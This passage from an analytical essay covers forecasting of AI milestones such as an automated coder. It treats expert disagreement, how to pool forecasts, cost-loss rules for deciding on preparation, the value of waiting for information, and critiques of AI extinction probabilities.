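The model tracks the coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programming at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that the uplift is now 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time.

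| Estimate changed | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| none | 21 months |
| uplift is now 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months |
| uplift is now 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible | 44 months |
| doubling takes 3.5 months, as the Anthropic surveys suggest after a correction | 15 months |
| an automated coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the group's full model | 25 months |

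Two people who fully accept this model could therefore disagree by two and a half years because they trust different measurements of how much AI helps programmers today. The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, on the other hand, probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Better measurement would narrow this kind of disagreement.

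Better measurement would do less to resolve disagreements about the model. Someone who thinks general AI needs a missing idea will not accept any extrapolation of coding uplift, however well it is measured. Lifland accepts the approach but adds time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He did the same in 2025, when he forecast 2030 for a similar milestone although an earlier model pointed to December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

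He and Kokotajlo use the same data and the same model, but their median forecasts in the spring were two years apart. They had chosen different values for several parameters, and they also disagreed about considerations outside the model. The AI Futures Project describes the biggest of these as "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is leading. Measurements probably won't resolve that disagreement before the milestone is reached.

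Experts disagree partly because their individual opinions are unstable. In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked and found they were close to Lifland's on both milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10. The average expert rating rose by only 0.2, but about a quarter of participants changed their rating by more than a point, some up and some down.

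Forecasters' incentives are harder to measure. Researchers at AI companies who predict early dates may gain from the attention, and people who hold shares in those companies can bet on prediction markets to influence what others believe. The AI Futures forecasters nevertheless give company researchers' early dates a little weight. They argue that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some expecting it must count slightly in its favour. They add that these researchers say the same in private, where they have less to gain from exaggeration.

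People in similar jobs disagree widely about AI progress, which suggests that incentives don't cause most of the disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public which of three scenarios AI progress would most resemble by 2030, and what would happen to the American economy. Answers differed much less between the groups than within them. Among the AI experts, the middle half of answers for the fastest scenario ran from 5% to 20%. This is only weak evidence about company staff, who made up about half of the AI experts.

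### Uncertainty within and between experts

Suppose a planner has removed the confusion over definitions and asked three invented experts about one precisely worded milestone.

| Expert | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | Chance of arrival by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 85% |
| B | 15% | 50% |
| C | 3% | 20% |

A's median date is the end of 2030, B's is the end of 2040 and C's is later still. The planner is uncertain for two reasons. Each expert is unsure, and the planner does not know which expert to believe. If the planner gives the three equal weight, the law of total variance splits the uncertainty exactly:

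total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' average forecasts

or, in symbols, Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | expert)] + Var(E[Y | expert]). Here Y is 1 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 and 0 if it does not. An expert who gives it probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for A, 0.1275 for B and 0.0291 for C, an average of 0.1355. The three probabilities themselves have a variance of 0.0398. The total is 0.1753, so disagreement accounts for about 23% of it.

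That share seems small for experts whose probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 17. But a yes-or-no event is very uncertain even when everyone agrees on its probability, and the total would have been the same if all three experts had said 23%. A small share therefore does not mean the dispute is unimportant. If A is right, the milestone is as likely as not to arrive within about four years, while if C is right, a planner could almost ignore that possibility.

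Karger and colleagues applied the same formula to real forecasts. Respondents gave the values they thought the economy had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of staying below, both overall and in the fastest AI scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers, dropped inconsistent sets, and pooled the rest. The table shows how much of the variance came from differences between forecasters.

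| Group | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 16% | 20% | 12% | 40% |
| AI experts | 15% | 32% | 16% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 11% | 19% | 16% | 26% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that each forecaster's own uncertainty is much larger than the disagreement between forecasters. That holds for 2030 but much less well for 2050, and it is false for the AI experts' forecasts of the labour force, where disagreement accounts for most of the variance. A planner who consulted only one AI expert about employment in 2050 would see well under half of the uncertainty.

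The researchers also examined why the economists disagreed. Differences over how fast AI will improve accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in forecast GDP growth for 2030, while disagreement about what the economy would do at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16.1%. The first share was small even though a quarter of the economists gave the fastest AI scenario a 6.7% chance or less and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This contrasts with Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that disputes over AI's economic effects are mostly about how fast AI will improve.

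This result depends on the economists' view that AI would change growth little by 2030. Their median forecast was 2.0% a year with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. In the study's worked example, two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 6% to 8% with rapid progress and little more than 2% otherwise, so the difference between the scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance. Each scenario also combined software with robotics, so two economists who chose the same one may have pictured different machines. A planner preparing for an AI ability, such as automated hacking, needs to know how fast AI will progress, so economists' agreement about GDP doesn't help.

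### Combining three experts into one forecast

A planner who needs a single probability can combine several experts' forecast distributions into one pooled forecast. The simplest way is to average the probabilities, which gives about 23% by 2030 and 52% by 2040.

Another way to pool the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For 2030, A's odds are 1, B's are 0.176 and C's are 0.031. Their product is 0.0055, and the cube root of that, the geometric mean, is 0.176. This converts back to a probability of 0.176 / 1.176, or about 15%. For 2040, the odds are 5.67, 1 and 0.25, their geometric mean is 1.12, and the pooled probability is about 53%.

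| Method | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 23% | 52% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 53% |
| Middle expert's answer | 15% | 50% |

The choice of method hardly matters for 2040, because A and C are on opposite sides of 50% and roughly cancel out on either scale. They do not cancel out for 2030, because A thinks the chances are even, C puts the odds at 32 to 1 against, and nobody is equally confident in the other direction. The odds method gives such strong doubt much more influence. If C had said 1% instead of 3%, the average would have dropped by less than one percentage point, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 15% to 11%. Hardly any expert has a record that could show which answer was better calibrated.

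The method used to combine experts' forecasts usually matters most for early arrival, because some experts give it a probability near zero. If a preparation would not be ready until the end of 2030, the same three experts' forecasts imply a 23% chance that the milestone arrives before then by one method and 15% by the other.

The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If the three experts hold rival models of progress, and the planner thinks one of them is right but can't tell which, the average of their probabilities is correct, because it is the probability the planner would get by picking an expert at random and fully believing them.

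If the experts know different things, the average of their forecasts can be badly wrong. Karger and colleagues cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) that averaging well-calibrated forecasts gives a miscalibrated one. Suppose a milestone will arrive if and only if engineers clear two independent hurdles, each with a 50% chance. One expert knows whether the first was cleared, and another knows whether the second was. Each says 50% if their hurdle was cleared and 0% if it wasn't, so both are perfectly calibrated. But when both say 50%, their average is 50% and the milestone is certain to arrive. When one says 50% and the other 0%, their average is 25% and it will never arrive. The geometric mean of odds correctly gives 0% in the second case but still gives 50% in the first. The experts would do better to tell each other what they know, which would give them the right answer in both cases.

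AI forecasters have seen most of the same public evidence and differ more over how to interpret it, which favours taking a plain average of their forecasts. Staff at AI companies are the exception, because they have seen systems and data that others have not. Asking them what they have seen, where they are free to answer, would be more useful than including their probabilities in the average.

### Weighting by track record

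Equal weights seem wrong if one expert has been right more often. In the example, counting A twice raises the average for 2030 to about 30%, and counting C twice lowers it to 18%, so weights can matter as much as the pooling method. But a record that justifies unequal weights is hard to find, since short-range accuracy had almost no relationship to long-range views in the 2022 tournament. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the economists' study, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes that the study's forecasts will show over time whose predictions to trust, but the study's earliest forecasts of the economy are for 2030.

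Even watching for the milestone may not settle the dispute for a long time. Suppose the planner starts with equal weights and updates them according to how well each expert predicted the outcome. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, A's weight rises from 33% to 74% and C's falls to 4%. If it has not arrived by then, after four years of waiting, A still has 22%, B has 37% and C has 42%, so all three forecasts are still worth considering.

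A shorter test is possible if the experts can find a question about the next year or so on which their models differ. For people who disagree about when automated coders will arrive, that question might be how fast coding uplift grows. General forecasting skill would then matter less than whose view of progress better fits events.

### AI forecasters

Planners can now also get forecasts from AI systems. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard short-range questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer hundreds of related questions cheaply.

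Such systems have forecast AI progress badly, which makes them less suitable for judging disputes between human experts about it. In the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced its disputed proof in September. Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for such misses. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, and this method may not suit a field that changes so fast. Alternatively, the misses may be a single piece of bad luck, because the same advance improves many AI results at once. Only the first explanation is a reason to move the systems' dates for AI earlier.

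Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI forecasters do not reason well from a particular expert's assumptions, which might otherwise help to compare the experts. When told to assume that AI will arrive soon, a system raises its probabilities on every AI question without working out what follows from the assumption. In tests about a year earlier, AI systems were also much worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Planners need answers to such questions, and the researchers expect the systems to improve at them only gradually.

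Consulting several AI systems adds little to consulting one, because their errors are strongly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of r, averaging n forecasts reduces the error variance as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones would. Three systems with a correlation of 0.77 would therefore be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand to about 1.3. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

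The correlation of 0.77 overstates how far the systems share mistakes. Spiro measures an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, so two systems that correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors although neither has made a mistake. The three models are also old and forecast much less accurately than the people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Still, they learned from much of the same text, including what human experts have written about AI. An AI system's agreement with expert B may mean only that many people who write about AI think as B does.

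### Disagreement, agreement and error

The spread between experts measures how much better their averaged forecast will score than they do on average, but not how wrong that forecast could be. For any group, the average of the experts' squared errors equals the squared error of their average forecast plus the variance between their forecasts. For A, B and C in 2030, that variance is 0.040. If the milestone does not arrive by then, their average Brier score will be 0.091 and the averaged forecast will score 0.051. If it does arrive, the scores will be 0.638 and 0.598. The difference is 0.040 in both cases, although the averaged forecast's own error is much larger if the milestone arrives.

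Wide disagreement therefore means that some of the experts are far off, but it doesn't limit how small or large the error of their pooled forecast can be. If all three had said 3% and the milestone had arrived by 2030, the variance between them would have been zero, but their pooled score would have been a very poor 0.94.

The closest evidence on whether pooled forecasts do worse in practice when experts disagree more is indirect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), AI systems predicted 3,068 results from 39 economics papers and gave a range for each. The ranges were wider for results that were harder to predict. But these ranges show how unsure each forecaster is rather than how much forecasters disagree, and the results came from studies that researchers had already planned in detail. Applying the finding to a dispute about the 2040s would be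 a guess.

Agreement among experts can also come from a shared assumption. In spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public gave almost the same forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of the year, and progress within weeks suggested that all three forecasts were too low. The groups probably started from the same published record and expected similar growth.

The AI Futures forecasters also found that different methods agreed. They estimated when an automated coder would arrive from METR's time horizon, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and got nearly the same date each time. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced their choices, although they tried not to look at the results first. Each method also extends a recent trend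 of rapid growth. If money or computing power ran short, all three trends could slow together, and the dates would be years too early even though they agreed.

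## How much preparation do the forecasts justify?

Combining experts' forecasts gives a planner a probability, but the planner still has to decide whether to act on it. Whether a 29% chance justifies spending money depends on what the preparation costs and how much harm it would prevent. The usual way to weigh the cost against the harm prevented comes from weather forecasting.

### The cost-loss rule

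Suppose a council has to decide whether to grit its roads tonight. Gritting costs the same whether or not ice forms. Leaving the roads alone costs nothing if they stay clear, but leads to a larger loss from accidents if they freeze. If the probability of ice is p, the average expense of not gritting is p × loss. Gritting is the cheaper choice on average when

cost < p × loss, or equivalently p > cost / loss.

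Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this reasoning to a 1922 work by Ångström, while Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits the rule to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. Richardson lists some ratios of cost to loss that other researchers had estimated, including about 3% for drying raisins and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. At those ratios, a 10% chance of bad weather is reason enough for a raisin grower to act, but not for a road gritter.

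When the event is a technology milestone, the loss must include only the harm that the preparation would prevent. If the milestone would do damage of 100 and the preparation would halve it, the avoidable loss is 50. The probability must cover only the period when the preparation works, because preparation that is not ready or has lapsed when the milestone arrives does not reduce the damage. Preparation is therefore justified if it costs less than the avoidable loss multiplied by the chance that the milestone arrives while the preparation works.

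Carter presents the rule as the best policy for a long series of similar decisions, in which good and bad luck even out. A government preparing for general AI decides only once, but it can still use the rule if it faces many unrelated risks of similar size. An organisation that a single loss would ruin should protect itself at lower probabilities than the rule requires. Carter tested a cautious strategy of this kind on five-hour forecasts of cloud height and visibility for aircraft at Seattle, and it cost about 9% more than the ordinary rule. Caution about a milestone could cost much more, because nobody knows how large the errors in milestone forecasts are.

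### Three experts and one preparation

Suppose a preparation costs $10 million, will be ready at the end of 2030, will last ten years and would prevent a loss of $50 million. The threshold is 10/50, or 20%. The table applies this threshold to the three invented experts, A, B and C.

| | Too early (by end of 2030) | While it works (2031–2040) | Later or never | Expected loss prevented | After the cost of 10 |
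|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 15% | 17.5 | +7.5 |
| B | 15% | 35% | 50% | 17.5 | +7.5 |
| C | 3% | 17% | 80% | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | 23% | 29% | 48% | 14.5 | +4.5 |

A and B favour the preparation and C opposes it, so if a planner trusts only one of them, the decision depends on which. If the preparation cost 5, all three would favour it, and if it cost 20, none would. The experts' disagreement affects the decision only if the cost is between 8.5 and 17.5, so it is worth checking whether the cost is in that range before paying anyone to resolve the dispute.

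The averaged forecast favours preparing. The geometric mean of the experts' odds does too. It puts the chance for the decade higher, at 38%, because it moves some of the probability from before the end of 2030 to the years after. But preparing would be the wrong decision if the averaged forecast's 29% overstated the true chance by a factor of more than 1.45. Proportional errors in the estimated loss or the cost of preparing matter just as much. If the planner had overestimated the chance and the loss by 15% each, and preparation cost 15% more than planned, the errors would multiply to a factor of 1.52, enough to make preparing a mistake.

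Even if 29% is exactly right, the preparation will be unnecessary or useless 71% of the time, and an auditor who looked only at the outcome might call it a waste. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, treat the fable as a cost-loss problem and suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. If responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 20%, the villagers should accept up to four false alarms for every real wolf.

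### Median dates and early arrival

Expert A's median date is the end of 2030 and Expert B's is the end of 2040. Both give a 35% chance that the milestone will arrive in the decade when the preparation would work, so they would make the same decision. A planner who asked only for their medians would see a ten-year gap and miss this agreement.

Weather forecasters had a similar problem when they named only the most likely weather. Carter points out that a forecast of "rain" then means a chance above 50%, which suits only people whose threshold for taking precautions is 50%. Richardson found that yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead were useless to anyone with a threshold below 20% or above 60%, while forecasts that gave probabilities helped a much wider range of people. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, likewise concluded that forecasters could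 make their forecasts more valuable by communicating them better, without becoming more skilful. For a technology milestone, a useful forecast gives the chance that the milestone will arrive during the period when the preparation would be effective.

Expecting a milestone sooner can weaken the case for a slow preparation. Suppose A saw impressive new results and raised the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 from 50% to 75%, and by the end of 2040 from 85% to 92%. The chance of arrival in the decade between would fall from 35% to 17%, the same as C's figure, so A would now oppose the preparation despite being more worried than before.

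RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, acknowledges that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation it recommends may come too late. It treats this as an argument for urgency. That is right where more money would speed up the preparation, but if a preparation can't be finished any faster, a high chance of early arrival is a reason to spend the money on something else.

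The same method shows how much speed is worth. Suppose a faster version of the preparation would be ready at the end of 2028 and would still last until the end of 2040. If each expert's probability for the next four years is spread evenly, A gives a 25% chance that the milestone arrives during the two extra years of protection, B gives 7.5% and C gives 1.5%. A would pay up to 12.5 more for the faster version, B up to 3.75 and C up to 0.75. A and B disagree about how much to pay for speed, even though they agree about whether the slow version is worth buying.

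### Estimating a catastrophic loss

People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. The RAND review warns that this argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending, and that over-preparing has downsides that are easy to overlook, such as regulation that discourages research. The cost-loss rule limits spending only if someone can estimate the loss.

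In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimated how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. After allowing for the limited effect of spending, Jones found in his main calculation that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It is at least 1% in most of the cases he tried, even with no value placed on future generations. It is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

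The result depends heavily on how well spending works. Jones's main calculation assumes that half of the risk is removable, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that. He did not measure these values, and he also tried others from zero to nearly 100%. His model also leaves out lead time, because the danger comes once, at the end of the period, after all the spending has taken effect. If A were right about the date and the spending took until the end of 2030 to work, there would be a 50% chance that it came too late.

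### Starting now or a year later

Planners can also postpone a preparation. Suppose the protection is permanent, like a sea wall that needs no upkeep, and costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50 as before. If work starts a year later, it will be ready at the end of 2031 instead of 2030. The planner earns a year's interest on the cost, which is 0.5 at 5%, but has no protection during 2031. Starting now is better than starting a year later if

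loss × chance of arrival in 2031 > interest rate × cost.

With these numbers, starting is better than delaying if the chance of arrival in 2031 is above 1%. If each expert's probability for the decade is spread evenly across the years, A and B give 3.5% to that year and C gives 1.7%. The delay would save 0.5 but add an expected loss of 1.75 according to A and B, or 0.85 according to C. All three now favour starting, including C, who opposed the ten-year version.

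They favour the permanent protection only if it is worth its cost, which requires at least a 20% chance that the milestone arrives after 2030. A and B meet that threshold because they each give 35% to the first decade alone. C gives that decade 17%, so C would have to give later years at least another 3%. If C thought the milestone would come by 2040 or never, C would oppose the permanent protection too.

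C's answer also depends on spreading the chance evenly across the years. C gives 3% to the four years before the end of 2030 and 17% to the ten years after, so C probably thinks the yearly chance is rising. If it rises steadily, the chance for 2031 is about 1.1%, and C has hardly any reason to prefer starting now.

The calculation assumes that preparing will cost the same and take as long next year, that the planner learns nothing in the meantime, and that a loss counts equally whenever it happens. Charging interest on the cost without discounting the loss makes sense if the loss would grow at about the interest rate, for instance because more businesses come to depend on whatever the milestone threatens. If the loss would stay at 50 and the planner discounts it at 5% a year, a loss in 2031 counts as about 40 today. The threshold then rises from 1% to 1.25%, and all three experts' probabilities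 still exceed it if they are spread evenly.

Discounting matters more for the ten-year preparation because most of the losses it prevents would come later. Their average value today would be about 33, which would raise the threshold for preparing from 20% to 31%. At this discount rate, the averaged forecast of 29% would no longer justify preparing.

### What a better forecast is worth

Before spending 10 on the ten-year preparation, the planner could pay for more research into the date. If the planner knew for certain whether the milestone would arrive between 2031 and 2040, they would need to prepare only 29% of the time, at an average cost of 2.9. Without that knowledge, the planner's best choice is to prepare and spend 10. The difference, 7.1, is the value of a perfect forecast and the most that any forecast could be worth.

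Finding out which expert is right would be worth much less. If A or B is right, the planner still prepares. If C is right, the planner saves 10 by not preparing and accepts an expected loss of 8.5, for a gain of 1.5. With equal weights, C has a one in three chance of being right, so resolving the dispute is worth only 0.5, or 7% of the value of a perfect forecast. The planner would still not know when the milestone will arrive, because each expert is uncertain too.

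A forecast is worth most when the planner's probability is close to the threshold. If the averaged forecast were 20%, a perfect forecast would be worth 8. It would be worth 2 at 5% and 1 at 90%, because it would rarely change the planner's decision.

The 0.5 also assumes that the answer comes at once. If it takes time, the planner may have to pay more to finish by the same date. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, extended the cost-loss rule to this problem. They imagine the organiser of a Saturday event, who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or wait for a better forecast on Friday, when cancelling costs more. The organiser's expected expense from waiting is

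(chance of acting later × later cost) + (chance of not acting × chance the event happens anyway × loss).

In the three-expert case, a planner who waits would act later if A or B proved right, which has a two-in-three chance. If C proved right, the planner would not act and would face a 17% chance of losing 50. At the original price of 10, waiting costs 9.5 on average. If rushing the work raised the price above 10.75, waiting would cost more than preparing now, so a rush charge of 7.5% is enough to cancel the benefit of resolving the dispute.

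Jewson and colleagues' method led to better decisions than three simpler ones in tests on simulated temperature forecasts. But it requires knowing how much the next forecast is likely to differ from the current one, which weather services can estimate from long records. There are only a few surveys from which to estimate this for AI milestones, and the surveyed researchers' median date for machines surpassing people at every task moved more than a decade earlier between 2022 and 2023.

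### Waiting when money can't be recovered

Waiting for news before starting a preparation has value because most of the spending is irreversible. If a planner could cancel and get the money back, there would be no reason to wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule for when to commit. An investor should start an irreversible project only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that new information will show the project to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

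Waiting for more information before investing in a project is worthwhile only if the information could be bad news, since good news would confirm the decision to invest. For a preparation, bad news would be evidence that the milestone won't arrive while the protection works. If a planner already favours a preparation, a study that could only make arrival in that period look more likely is no reason to delay it.

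Bernanke also notes that uncertainty is no reason to wait if it is unlikely to shrink soon. If experts will probably still disagree in five years about when AI milestones will arrive, governments that wait for agreement before preparing, as people sometimes argue they should, will go without protection and learn little.

Two years later, McDonald and Siegel calculated in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, it could be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. In the three-expert example, the expected benefit is only 1.45 times the cost. But McDonald and Siegel's figure is for projects whose benefits and costs change unpredictably over time. It shouldn't serve as a general rule for milestones, because the event the planner fears may happen during the wait.

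The permanent protection shows how close the choice can be. Suppose waiting a year would reveal which expert is right, and C expects nothing after 2040. Waiting also has a benefit that the delay rule left out. If the milestone arrives during the year, the planner saves the whole 10, because the protection would have come too late.

| Expert who proves right | Saved by waiting | Added expected loss | Net effect of waiting |
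|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.69 | 1.75 | 0.06 worse |
| B | 0.86 | 1.75 | 0.89 worse |
| C | 10 (no protection built) | 8.5 | 1.5 better |

Waiting is better by an average of 0.18, or about 2% of the cost, even though the expected benefit of the protection is well above its cost. A, who expects the milestone soonest, is almost indifferent between starting now and starting next year, because A gives a 12.5% chance that the milestone will arrive within the year and make the spending pointless.

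No real study is likely to resolve the dispute in a year. A study that either identified the right expert or left the planner no better informed would need about a 70% chance of success to justify a year's wait. The experts' own forecasts suggest that the real chance is far lower, since even four years without the milestone would leave all three views credible. If C gives at least a 3% chance to arrival after 2040, the study also could not show that starting now was a mistake, so the planner should start now.

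Some preparations can begin with a cheap first step. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, includes a small trial as a third option besides committing and waiting. A trial is useful only if it improves what the company can do when it later decides. A trial might shorten the planner's remaining work enough that the protection would still be ready at the end of 2030 even if the main spending began a year later. The added loss for A and B would then disappear. If the planner also learned during that year which expert was right, the trial would be worth up to about 1.3.

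### Correcting for past errors

All these calculations assume the experts' probabilities are reliable. Richardson explains that weather services can correct unreliable probabilities by relabelling them. If it rains on only half the days with a stated 80% chance, a user can treat 80% as 50%. This works because forecasters have made many similar forecasts and seen the results, but nobody has such a record for AI milestones decades away.

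Other forecasting records don't show a consistent bias. Doctors running clinical trials expected to finish much sooner than they did, while experts forecasting AI test scores mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the original dates scored better than any version that moved them earlier or later. A planner applying one multiplier would have to decide in advance which of these records AI milestones will follow. It is safer to try a range of corrections and see which would change the decision.

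The next table does this for the ten-year preparation, with the threshold still at 20%. It counts waiting times from the end of 2026 and spreads each expert's probability evenly within each period. If real waits are twice as long as forecast, for example, the years 2031 to 2040 correspond to 2029 to 2033 in the experts' forecasts. The experts gave no figures for the years after 2040, so the last two rows show minimums.

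| Real wait compared with forecast | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twice as long | 36% | 18% | 7% | 20% |
| 1.5 times as long | 35% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| as forecast | 35% | 35% | 17% | 29% |
| two-thirds as long | at least 28% | at least 28% | at least 14% | at least 23% |
| half as long | at least 21% | at least 21% | at least 10% | at least 17% |

Under the averaged forecast, preparing is still justified if the milestone takes 1.5 times as long as the experts think, or two-thirds as long. If it takes twice as long, the case for and against preparing is about even. If it takes half as long, preparing is justified provided the experts give, on average, about a 3% chance of the milestone arriving in the 14 years after 2040. Longer waits barely affect A's figure, because some of the probability A gave to arrival before the end of 2030 would move into the period when the preparation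 works.

Experts may also be wrong about whether a milestone will happen, not just when. Overstating the chance by a factor of 1.45 would flip the decision, and past overstatements fall on both sides of that figure. Experts on nuclear weapons overstated the number of new nuclear powers over 25 years by a factor of about 1.3. Clinical investigators overstated their treatments' chance of success by a factor of about 1.4. On the likely reading of their 1967 list, Kahn and Wiener overstated by a factor of at least 1.8 the share of innovations that would arrive. A planner worried about an error that large could look for a cheaper preparation. One that cost 7 and prevented the same loss would be worthwhile even if the experts had overstated the chance by a factor of two.

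A planner willing to estimate how likely each correction is can weight the results by those estimates and average them. Weighting the table's three middle rows equally gives at least 25%, which is still above the threshold. But the weights are also guesses, and a planner who doesn't trust them needs a way to choose that doesn't depend on a single probability.

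## What if the probabilities cannot be trusted?

Some probabilities may be too unreliable to use, even after weighting or correction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue this about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as advice to private companies. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to those who disagree, and that a probability can't help with this unless somebody can explain where it came from.

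### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

Forecasters can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as car insurers do when they count accidents among drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

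A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, so they can estimate the chance of one large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and how governments will respond to it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that figure would describe current AI rather than the future systems people are worried about.

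Without other grounds for a probability, forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, unsupported by quantitative models.

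A good track record would not show whom to believe, because the usual scores hardly penalise a forecaster for exaggerating very small chances. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion events for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

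The trillion figure overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the tiny difference in their skill. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough. A direct check of calibration needs even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, at least one should happen about 95% of the time, so a record with none would suggest that the 1% was too high. But nobody has a record on hundreds of events that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds.

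### Which objections apply to dates

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasting milestones, which they call "more achievable and meaningful". They think that someone who has predicted several AI milestones well will probably do well on others. Their main complaint is about how milestones are defined. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

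| Objection | Catastrophe caused by AI | Arrival of an AI milestone |
|---|---|---|
| no similar past cases | applies | applies to general AI, much less to test scores |
| no reliable theory | applies | applies to dates decades away |
| scores hardly penalise exaggerated small chances | applies | matters only for chances near zero |
| nobody can score the forecast | always true of extinction | true only until the date passes |
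| unclear what would count | a minor problem for extinction | often a serious problem |

They may be too hopeful about dates decades away, since short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no relationship to long-range views.

Even with a reliable date, a planner who wants to prevent a catastrophe would still need to know the chance that the milestone leads to one. The tournament's two median estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of about eight. In the three-expert example, a factor of 1.45 was enough to reverse the decision.

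### Waiting for scientific agreement

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger from AI but has some sympathy for their standard of evidence. She compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours even when a rumour might help a careful thinker reach the truth. Strict rules about evidence make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emissions, probably about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. But the rules also allow people who start with very different beliefs to agree on what scientists have established. Cotra thinks that governments that relied less on science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

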